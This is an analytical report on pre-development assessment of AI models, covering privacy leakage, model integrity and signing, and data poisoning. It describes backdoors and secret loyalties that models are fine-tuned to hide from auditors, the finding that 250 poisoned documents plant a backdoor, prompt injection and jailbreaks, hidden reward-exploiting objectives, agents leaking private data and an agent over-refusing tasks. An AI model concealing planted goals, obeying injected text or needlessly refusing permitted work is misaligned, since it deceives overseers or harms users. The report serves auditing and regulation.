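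Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. These probabilities come from randomness in the procedure, without which the guarantee would not be useful. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the record has no effect on the probability of any result.

Suppose an observer thinks a certain record is equally likely to have been in the training data or not, and then examines the finished model. By Bayes' rule, his new odds are his old odds multiplied by the ratio of the model's probability with the record to its probability without it. If we ignore δ, that ratio is at most e^ε. With ε = 2, even odds become at most about 7.4 to 1, which means he can be at most about 88% confident that the record was included. If he had started at 1%, he could reach only about 7%. With ε = 8, an observer who starts at even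 odds could reach 99.97%, so that value guarantees very little privacy in the worst case.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training algorithm. At each step, the algorithm calculates how each example would adjust the weights and shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a maximum size to that size, which limits the influence of any one example. It then averages the adjustments and adds random noise to conceal the influence that remains. Software adds up the privacy lost over all the steps.

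The guarantee covers one record, but a person's data may appear in several. If an address appears in *k* records, applying the inequality once for each gives a factor of up to e^(kε). For seven records and ε = 2, this bound is about 1.2 million, too high to guarantee any practical protection, though the actual leakage may be far lower.

### What the guarantee costs

Google applied differential privacy throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest open-weight language model trained this way from the start. They report ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They count repeated sequences separately, and their data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, so the example of seven records could apply here.

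To test for memorisation, Google's researchers took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They detected no memorisation, even when they allowed for small differences. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had shown some. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no memorisation in a million independent samples puts the rate below about 3 in a million. The differential privacy proof is more valuable than this test because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried, provided that Google implemented the algorithm correctly.

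Private training made VaultGemma much less capable, and it performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11% on a trivia test on which Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 40%. More computing alone would not easily close the gap. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary model trained with the same amount of computing. They also found that extra computing sometimes helped very little unless the developer had more data or accepted a weaker privacy guarantee. Their experiments stopped at 778 million parameters, so the figures for a frontier model are uncertain.

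Private training also seems to make models less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%. VaultGemma did no better on science than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, even though the science articles were all newer than GPT-2 XL and were probably in VaultGemma's training data.

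VaultGemma, the private model, tended to make things up rather than just know fewer rare facts. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model on invented facts. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even when each fact appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. The checking software is imperfect, and Gemma 3 differs from VaultGemma in more than privacy. But VaultGemma also scored below two other Gemma models, and human checkers found a similar effect in a model trained privately only during fine-tuning. A false claim about a named person can hurt that person as much as a true one, so making things up may undo some of the privacy gain.

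A rule that required differential privacy throughout pretraining would therefore slow AI progress by making each model worse, however quickly the assessors worked. The requirement is easier to justify for fine-tuning on a hospital's records or customers' conversations, where the data are more sensitive and less of the model's general knowledge is at risk. Sinha and colleagues point out that applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected, and that calling such a model private could give people a false sense of security.

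### Audits with many training runs, one or none

A privacy audit tries to measure leakage by attacking a model. A differential privacy proof gives an upper limit on leakage, and a successful attack gives a lower limit. Suppose a developer claims ε = 2, and an auditor's attack correctly flags 60% of the records that were in the training data and wrongly flags 5% of those that were not. If δ is ignored, differential privacy requires the true positive rate to be at most e^ε times the false positive rate. The ratio here is 12, so ε must be at least ln 12, or about 2.5, and the claim is false. A real audit would also allow for sampling error.

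In the traditional form of this audit, the auditor trains the model many times, with and without a given record, and measures how well the attack distinguishes the two cases. Nobody will repeat the pretraining of a frontier model for this purpose. A newer method needs only one training run. The auditor randomly chooses which of many records to include in the training data, then attacks the finished model once.

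The records are often canaries, which are invented records planted for the test. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, have a language model write them with its randomness turned up. The text looks roughly like real emails but is odd enough to be identifiable. They add 3,000 canaries to the fine-tuning data and keep another 3,000 out. In one attack, they give the model 50 tokens of a canary and check whether it produces the next ten. The held-out canaries show how often the model would get those tokens right by luck. Since the canaries contain nobody's data, auditors can read them freely, and can repeat some of them to see how much repetition increases the risk.

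Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the run that produces the final model, so that the audit examines the model people will use. An auditor must then arrange the test before training begins, and a regulator who asks for it a week before release is too late.

An outside auditor who arrives after training has to work with records already known to be in or out of the training data. Because the auditor did not choose these records at random, the audit can raise a serious false alarm. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, imagine a procedure that ignores its data and always produces the same result, so it cannot leak. The known members are books from before 2020, and the non-members are from after 2023. A classifier can separate the two groups by vocabulary and topic, and a careless auditor would report a leak.

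This also happens with real benchmarks. One popular test set takes its members from older Wikipedia articles and its non-members from newer ones. Maricato trained a classifier on the words in the articles, without querying a language model, and it scored 0.97 at separating the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tests run on this set could therefore have made almost any model appear to leak.

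Cebere and colleagues correct for the problem by estimating, from the text alone, how likely each record is to be a member. They then count only the attack's success beyond that estimate as leakage. The method works when members and non-members overlap enough, and it gave useful results on a small language model and an image classifier. If every member is old and every non-member is new, there is little to compare, and no correction will help much.

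A privacy audit is better suited to failing a model than to passing one. High measured leakage in a valid audit can justify failing the model because the attack succeeded. Low measured leakage may only reflect a weak attack, and canaries may be easier or harder to extract than the records people worry about.

### When an agent tells the wrong person

A model that had memorised nothing could still violate someone's privacy. The most useful account of this problem is Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which is distinct from model integrity. It defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of its setting. For example, a patient who tells her doctor about her depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not her employer. The information is the same in both cases, but telling her employer would violate her privacy. A filter that blocks "sensitive" words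 would treat both cases the same way, so it would get at least one of them wrong.

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested whether computer-use agents, which are models that operate a person's applications for them, disclose information they should leave out. In each of 117 scenarios, the agent had access to apps such as a calendar, messages and a to-do list, and had to send or save something for a particular recipient. Only some of the items belonged in the result. Although nobody was attacking the agents, 12 of the 15 leaked information in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%.

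Leakage ranged from 13.7% of the scenarios for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini was also the best at completing the tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of the scenarios, but it refused to act in 41.9%, and it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted. An agent could pass a threshold on leakage alone by doing nothing, so an assessor should measure leakage only on attempted tasks, or also set a minimum for completed tasks.

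Goel and Gurevych built the scenarios with a search procedure that favoured those in which other models had leaked, so the two-thirds leak rate does not show how often agents leak in normal use. They read the results as a ranking of agents under stress. Some of the judgments are also debatable. In one example, the user says that Nora wants a status update and asks the agent to send her what remains on the to-do list. The agent sends all 12 items, including the vet and the plumber, and the scoring counts this as a serious violation. A literal-minded human assistant might have done the same. But hardly anyone would defend the agent that put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague.

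The failures seem fairly easy to reduce. In one remedy, the developers' instructions told the agent to name the recipient and what would be appropriate to share with them before writing anything. Across three models, leakage in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents completed more tasks. A separate filter that removed suspicious items also cut leakage, but it deleted so much that most messages became useless. A developer that failed this test could change the instructions and repeat the test without retraining the model, which might take days. The remaining 16% leakage rate would still be too high for many uses.

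Differential privacy would not have prevented these leaks, because the agents read the information while working. A developer would also have to repeat the test whenever the apps or instructions around the model change.

### A dashboard that can hide a privacy failure

Organisations that use AI models also have to decide whether to go ahead with them, and the staff who decide often cannot run the tests themselves. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard of the same name that the French bank BNP Paribas uses for these decisions. The dashboard runs public benchmarks and scores a model on each of 12 technical requirements, based on a reading of the EU's AI Act. In a small trial, people answered questions about test results in an average of 30 seconds with the dashboard and 56 seconds with the raw files.

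The top of the dashboard shows a summary score out of 100, a weighted average of cyber resilience (35%), toxicity (25%), privacy (20%) and robustness (20%). A model that scored zero on privacy and full marks on the rest would get 80, which is above the higher of the dashboard's two thresholds (70). If a run does not test privacy, the software calculates the average from the other requirements, so omitting the test need not lower the score.

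Quériaux and colleagues call the summary a navigational aid rather than a verdict. The dashboard lists failed requirements first, reviewers can open each score to see the tests behind it, and an organisation can change the weights. A careful reviewer would notice the zero, but a busy manager may well look only at the 80, and a go/no-go assessment should not depend on which number someone reads. Privacy needs its own minimum score, which a system must meet however well it scores elsewhere.

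Reviewers also have to check that a privacy score measures the model. If the software that produces the score scans a fixed set of documents for names and addresses, every model will get the same score. That score may describe the documents accurately, but it can't help reviewers choose between models or decide whether to hold one back.

### What European law already asks

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer than most laws to requiring an assessment first. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside the regulation. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that a user could obtain such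 data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The test thus covers both the ability to leak and leaks that nobody intended. It sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Maricato's 16.6% hardly seems insignificant, but his attacker already had the text just before the address. Whether attackers are reasonably likely to have that text depends on the case. If it is on a public web page, the address is probably there too, but if it comes from a leaked file that someone has since taken offline, the model may be the only remaining source of the address.

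If a model fails the test, the GDPR applies to the model itself, and the developer needs a legal basis for processing the data. Failing the test does not make the model illegal. Developers often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. They must then show that they have a lawful interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

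Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation has to describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. If a high risk would remain despite these measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority has up to eight weeks to give advice and can add six more in complex cases. It can also order an organisation to stop processing, as some authorities have done with AI services.

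This is an existing example of "assess, then continue", with a time limit. But the developer writes its own assessment and judges whether the remaining risk is high, so it can avoid the waiting period by concluding that its measures are good enough. Outsiders may never see the reasoning, because the GDPR does not require the developer to publish the assessment.

### What a privacy threshold could demand today

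Testing cannot guarantee that a frontier model will never disclose personal data, but a regulator could set several narrower conditions that developers can meet.

Before pretraining, the developer could complete an impact assessment, search the data for private records and remove what it finds. It could also plant several thousand canaries at random, which it cannot do later. For fine-tuning on medical records or private conversations, the regulator could require differential privacy with a low ε, measured per person rather than per piece of text.

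After training, and before the company uses the model internally, testers could try to get the model to reveal real contact details from a random sample of its training documents. They would need several attempts per document, and comparable documents from outside the training data to measure how often the model guesses correctly. To pass, the model might have to reveal the details in fewer than 0.1% of documents, with 95% confidence. About 3,000 documents without a single success would show this. Pythia-6.9B would fail by a wide margin. Even 0.1% may be too lenient, because if 100 million training documents contained contact details, the details in up to 100,000 of them could still leak. For agents, the developer could run a contextual integrity test with the final instructions and tools, using norms that people in the relevant setting have agreed on beforehand.

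The testers would need access to the training data, which developers of frontier models rarely give to outsiders. Computing power is less of an obstacle. Maricato's main experiments took less than 50 hours on single ordinary chips. Barmina and colleagues used 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours to make about 6 trillion tokens of training data searchable, which is a lot for a university but little for a company that trains frontier models. Tests on a much larger model would need more computing power, but if the developer prepared them before training, they would probably delay the next step by days or weeks.

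## Model integrity: whether a model has been tampered with

A model could pass every privacy test even if someone had secretly altered it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. If a chief executive has the model retrained to favour him and tells almost nobody, the change violates integrity because it is secret, even if he authorised it.

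A developer that says nobody has tampered with its model makes three claims: that the model file is the one the developer signed, that nobody altered the data or the training systems, and that the model has no hidden behaviour. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them can be false while the others are true.

Suppose a developer buys 50,000 example conversations from a contractor for post-training. One of the contractor's employees has slipped in a few hundred that teach the model to recommend insecure software to government users. The developer doesn't notice, trains on the data, then signs and releases the model.

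| Claim | Main evidence | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| The file is the one the developer signed | Signature and hashes | True, and the check passes |
| Nobody altered the data or training systems | Records of data, code and access | False, but the developer's records look clean |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | Audit of the model | False if the model learned the lesson, and the audit may miss it |

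The developer's records show no tampering because they begin when the data arrived, after the employee had changed it. If he had changed the data later, the developer could have caught him by comparing it with the original. The third claim might still be true, since a model doesn't always learn what an attacker puts in its training data.

### Accuracy, alignment and confidentiality

A model has integrity if nobody has tampered with it, which is different from being accurate or aligned. An untampered model can still get the capital of Australia wrong, and it can develop bad behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

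Testers may find it hard to distinguish tampering from misalignment. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) recounts that xAI said this was unintended. A test of the model would give the same result whether or not someone had planted the behaviour. To find out whether someone had, an investigator would need to see training records and talk to staff.

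A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged, so checking the original for alterations won't detect the theft. But an intruder who can reach the weights may also be able to change them, and some defences work against both theft and tampering, such as restricting access and logging how people use it. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, which companies have only partly implemented, and integrity has no equivalent framework. Developers of open-weight models have no weights to keep secret, but their users still need to know whether anyone has altered the copy they downloaded.

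### What a signature proves

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and with a good modern method, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. To sign a model, the developer lists the hashes of all its files and signs the list with a secret key. A user recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and uses a public key to check that the developer signed the list.

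Companies have started signing models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, has adopted the same standard, as the Open Source Security Foundation reports in *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025).

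Someone who steals the secret key could sign an altered model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a partial remedy. The training software obtains a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model, and a log records the signature. A rogue insider who released a model in the company's name would leave a log entry that others could notice.

A signature can reveal only changes made between signing and checking. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that an insider could alter a model after training ends and before the company signs it for publication. The coalition therefore recommends signing as early as possible, and again at publication. It also says that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

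Most people use frontier models through an online service and never receive the weights, so they cannot check them. The company has to compare the weights on its own servers with the signed hashes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest doing this periodically, ideally through a hardware channel that software cannot interfere with.

People who run open-weight models often don't use the file the developer signed. Many download a quantised copy, in which someone else has rounded the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a laptop. The rounding changes the file's hash. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face. None included enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion reliably and get exactly the same file. If the person who made the copy signs it, the signature shows who made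 it, but not whether it is faithful to the original.

Better records would fix much of this. In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in one popular format from the published information. After they supplied two details the publishers had left out, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. But repeating the conversion would not help with the contractor's data in the example above, because that model was already corrupted before it was converted.

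### Records of the training

To support the second claim, the developer needs evidence about what happened before it signed the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what the developer could record about a training run: the versions and hashes of the datasets, the code, the software, the main settings, the type of chip, and the logs. The developer would sign this record and link it to the hash of the finished model. Before using the model, a company would check the record automatically and admit the model, block it, or quarantine it until someone supplied the missing evidence. The proposal to assess AI before continuing its development treats missing evidence in much the same way. Tan and colleagues have not yet reported how well their check works.

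Even a signed record is only a statement about which data went into the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that there is still no efficient way to link such a record cryptographically to the resulting model. An auditor could in theory repeat the training and compare the results, but a frontier training run is too expensive to repeat. Training also involves randomness, so two runs on the same data usually produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with either.

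Hashes are less useful during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to store a snapshot of the weights at every step, along with the data used, but expect this to need too much storage. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, one snapshot takes 2 terabytes, and 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Storing every thousandth snapshot would take only 200 terabytes, which a frontier developer can easily afford, and investigators could still narrow down when tampering had happened.

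Other measures come from ordinary computer security. A developer can keep training data in storage that nobody can overwrite, require two people to approve any change, and log who did what. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about senior executives, who can often override security controls and may influence an internal review. Someone outside the company should therefore hold a copy of the hashes, so that nobody inside can rewrite the record unnoticed.

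### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, for example when a rival government secretly reduces the accuracy of a coding model. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, for example by adding security flaws to a particular bank's software.

They think sabotage is relatively easy to detect because the model's test scores would fall. This is probably true of a large drop, but a small one might be much harder to notice, since the developer has no untouched copy of the new model for comparison and may blame a disappointing score on its own methods.

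The simplest form of subversion is a general political slant. Testers can find it by asking many political questions, though they may well disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a password in the prompt. A secret loyalty serves a person or group called the principal.

Banerjee and Aarne use "secret loyalty" mainly for models that scheme on their principal's behalf in many situations without needing a trigger. They think current models lack the ability to do this but may gain it soon. They say an attacker could use the same method as for a backdoor, and that the main difference is how capable the model is. A more capable model could work out for itself how to help its principal and avoid detection.

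*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses "secret loyalty" more broadly. Under its definition, a loyalty can be active all the time or only after a trigger, and the model may choose its own actions or always take the same one. A model can therefore have both a backdoor and a secret loyalty. If a coding assistant weakens encryption whenever it sees a certain company's name, it has a backdoor. If the attacker planted the backdoor to help a particular spy agency, the assistant also has a narrow secret loyalty.

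This overlap is useful to an assessor. Possible triggers are practically endless, but only a limited number of people would want a frontier model to be loyal to them, so an assessor can start with a list of names.

### An experiment with secret loyalties

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger describe giving models a secret loyalty and then trying to detect it. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models encouraged users who already held extreme views to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, when the act would benefit a particular politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

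In 200 new conversations that met these conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at each size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user did not meet the condition, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five fixed techniques, such as asking directly about hidden loyalties or writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting it continue. They made 30 attempts with each technique, running each of ten prompts three times. They also varied what the auditor knew. At first the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and later that they can have secret loyalties. In further versions, the auditor also knew the condition that activated the loyalty, the name of the politician, or both.

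No technique worked until the auditor knew the politician's name, even when the auditor knew the activating condition. With the name, the highest success rate was 17% of attempts, achieved by asking the 7-billion-parameter model direct questions. Just over half of the combinations of technique and model still found nothing.

The 17% is the share of attempts that revealed the loyalty (five of 30), and it understates what an auditor could learn from the whole audit. The original Qwen models never gave such an answer in these tests, so five of them would be very informative to an auditor who already suspected the right politician. For each of the three models, at least one technique succeeded in 10% of attempts or more, so the main difficulty was knowing whom to suspect.

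However, the name helped much less with three other models, whose training data contained only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% harmful conversations. These models still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable conversations, but no technique succeeded in more than one of its 30 attempts.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations. It could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals until it was given both the politician and the condition. Even then, false alarms were a serious problem. The smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40% of Petri's conversations, but its original version gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

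### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the training data. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were harmful. At 6.25%, three of five were harmful, and at 3.125%, one of three was. They point out that a single such conversation would be enough to start an investigation.

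They conclude that this method identifies harmful examples reliably, which seems too strong a claim for such small numbers. The three samples should have contained about 12, six and three harmful conversations, so fewer than half of them got the top rating. In each sample, two harmless conversations also got the top rating, roughly 2% of the harmless ones. In a post-training dataset of 60,000 conversations, about the size of Lamerton and Roger's own, that would mean about 1,200 false alarms, which a few people could read in a week.

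Nobody could do this for pretraining data, because 2% of 10 billion documents is 200 million. A small amount of bad data may also be enough to plant a backdoor, since researchers have done it with only 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne calculate from that result that an attacker could succeed against a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text by supplying about 287 million tokens of it. That is only 0.0003% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. The attacker would still have to get about 250,000 documents into the collection, which might attract attention.

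Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may learn to write training data that looks harmless to any inspector. Detecting tampering would then require auditing the model as well as inspecting the data.

### Going through the suspects

Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by itself. One of his reasons is that there are few plausible principals, so auditors could test for loyalty to each of them. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, such as senior officials of rival states and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if he includes every insider with access to training systems.

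Lamerton and Roger's experiment gives this idea some support, since a name was enough to expose their three main models. But they warn that trying every combination of principal and activating condition would take too much computing. With 25 principals, 100 conditions and 20 automated audits of each combination, auditors would have to run 50,000 audits. Testing many principals also makes false alarms more likely. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate, 25 independent tests would wrongly flag at least one principal in a clean model about 72% of the time.

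Comparing results across names would reduce this problem. Lamerton and Roger repeated one of their audits with the names of four other politicians. The auditor found apparent loyalty in 18% of attempts with the real politician's name, and in 4–8% with the others. A result of 6% would therefore mean little by itself, but 18% would stand out. Auditors could still miss a principal whose name they did not test.

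### Other hidden behaviours

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four human teams tried to identify an objective planted in a model, which was to get high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but four teams and one model are limited evidence, and a team cannot repeat the game once it knows the answer.

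Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent, which can repeat the game as often as needed. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. One behaviour was becoming more cheerful as the conversation went on, and another was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

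The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue. The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target. For the hardest type of model, the agent's average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool was much better than ordinary conversation.

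Banerjee and Aarne think black-box tests are unlikely to find backdoors, and that auditors who can examine a model's internals will often do better. In AuditBench, however, the best tools were black-box. Some white-box tools did help with certain models. For example, one showed the auditing agent that a model's internal activity related to AI regulation, and the agent then found a hidden bias against regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 before. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, made the agent less successful overall because models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on them.

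The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because many of the behaviours in AuditBench appear once the conversation reaches the right topic, whereas a backdoor may need a password that no tester will type. Access to a model's internals could matter more for finding a backdoor. AuditBench also does not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model, because every model in it has something to find. An agent with ten guesses can be wrong nine times and still succeed, but a regulator could not delay a model based on such guesses.

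### Small test models and frontier models

The models in these experiments are much smaller than frontier models, and researchers altered them on purpose. This could make the audits look either too good or too bad.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, readable part of a model's internals. Behaviour that arises more gradually during training may be harder to find. Real attackers may also have more money and better data than Lamerton and Roger, and they would not publish their methods. These are reasons to expect worse results on a frontier model.

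On the other hand, the loyalty Lamerton and Roger trained into their models was very narrow, and it appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in conversations that resembled the training data. A loyalty this narrow may be of little use to its principal, and a broader one would give auditors more chances to notice it. The auditors were also fairly weak. They made 30 attempts per technique or used a small AI model from 2025, whereas a frontier developer could make millions of attempts with a far better model. The loyalty appeared equally often at all three model sizes, but the largest model had only 32 billion parameters. The 17% and 58% figures are therefore not good estimates of the chance that an audit of a frontier model would succeed.

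### What an integrity assessment could require now

Nobody can yet prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, so a regulator would have to rely instead on complete records and on audits by people who have shown they can find planted behaviour.

Before training, the developer would record the source and hash of every dataset and give a copy of the hashes to an outside body. No single employee, including the chief executive, would be able to change the data. The developer could also test its filters by planting documents they ought to catch, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest. This has to start before training because nobody can reliably reconstruct missing records afterwards. Many existing models would therefore probably fail a strict rule, so it would make sense to apply the rule only to new training runs.

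During training, the developer would sign and store snapshots of the model at regular intervals, and audit it after pretraining and after each main phase of post-training. An AI model would read all of the post-training data and pass suspicious examples to people. That model should come from another company, because Banerjee thinks a single attacker is unlikely to have compromised every leading developer, so a model from elsewhere probably does not share the same hidden loyalty.

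Before the developer used the model internally, two people from different departments would check that the weights on its servers matched the signed ones. Outside auditors with access to the weights and training data would then look for hidden behaviour, including loyalty to each high-priority principal. To test the auditors, the regulator could first give them ten versions of the model, five with a planted behaviour, without saying which. If the auditors found only two of the five, or accused three of the clean versions, the regulator would have little reason to trust their verdict on the real model. The developer could prepare the altered versions by fine-tuning, so this test would not require another pretraining run.

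If a hash did not match or a record was missing, the next step would wait until the company had explained why. If an audit found a hidden loyalty, the company might reply that it had arisen by accident, as xAI said of Grok 4. The records would help show whether someone had planted the loyalty, but the next step should wait either way, because the model would favour the same person even if nobody had intended it to.

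## Adversarial data: poisoned training data and hostile inputs

To alter a model directly, someone needs access to its developer or one of the developer's suppliers, but far more people can write a web page that a model will learn from or read. During training, poisoned data teaches the model something its developer did not intend. Hostile inputs are text, images or files that someone has crafted to make a finished model misbehave.

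Poisoning is usually harder to fix than hostile inputs. A company can often block a hostile input by adjusting a filter, but the effects of poisoned data are stored in the model's weights.

### Types of attack and the limits of defences

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a classification of these attacks as voluntary guidance. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by when they act, what the attacker wants, and what he controls and knows. Three of their types cover most adversarial data:

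| Attack | When it acts | What the attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Planted web pages teach a coding model to suggest insecure code |
| Direct prompting | Use | The prompts | A user talks a chatbot into giving instructions it should refuse to give |
| Indirect prompt injection | Use | Material the model reads | Hidden text on a hotel's web page makes an assistant forward the user's email |

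A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that gets around the developer's restrictions. The user is the attacker, and the victim is usually someone else. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is often the victim and may never learn that anything happened.

An attacker may want to stop the model from working, make it serve their own purposes, extract private information, or use it for something the developer forbids. NIST calls the second goal an "integrity violation", even if nobody has altered the model itself.

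Hostile inputs work largely because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has to determine which parts to follow. When an assistant reads the hotel's page, it receives the user's request and the page's hidden text in the same form. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to an old flaw in database software that let text a visitor typed into a form run as a command.

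Vassilev and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about defences. Few come with any proof, and some theoretical results suggest that complete protection is impossible. According to one, if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt exists that will bring the behaviour out. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. However, the result does not establish how long an attacker would need to find the prompt, and a weakness that takes a century to find poses little practical risk. Vassilev and colleagues still favour testing before release, because it can make an attack require more effort than most attackers are willing or able to put in.

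Filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs are often models too, so an attacker can fool them, and they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. Vassilev and colleagues therefore advise developers to assume, when building applications, that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. They deliberately leave open how an organisation should use this evidence to decide whether to develop or use an AI system, which a go/no-go assessment has to settle.

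### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of the data, poisoning a collection of 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens, and larger collections would take more. Large models would then be fairly safe because they are trained on so much data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The training data ranged from 6 billion tokens for some of the smallest models to 260 billion for the largest. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

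The planted behaviour was a simple backdoor, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and the amount of clean data made little difference. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

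The team found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely affected the number of poisoned examples needed. This backdoor would be far more useful to a criminal than one that produces gibberish, but the criminal would have to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, which developers collect more selectively than web pages.

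### What remains untested at frontier scale

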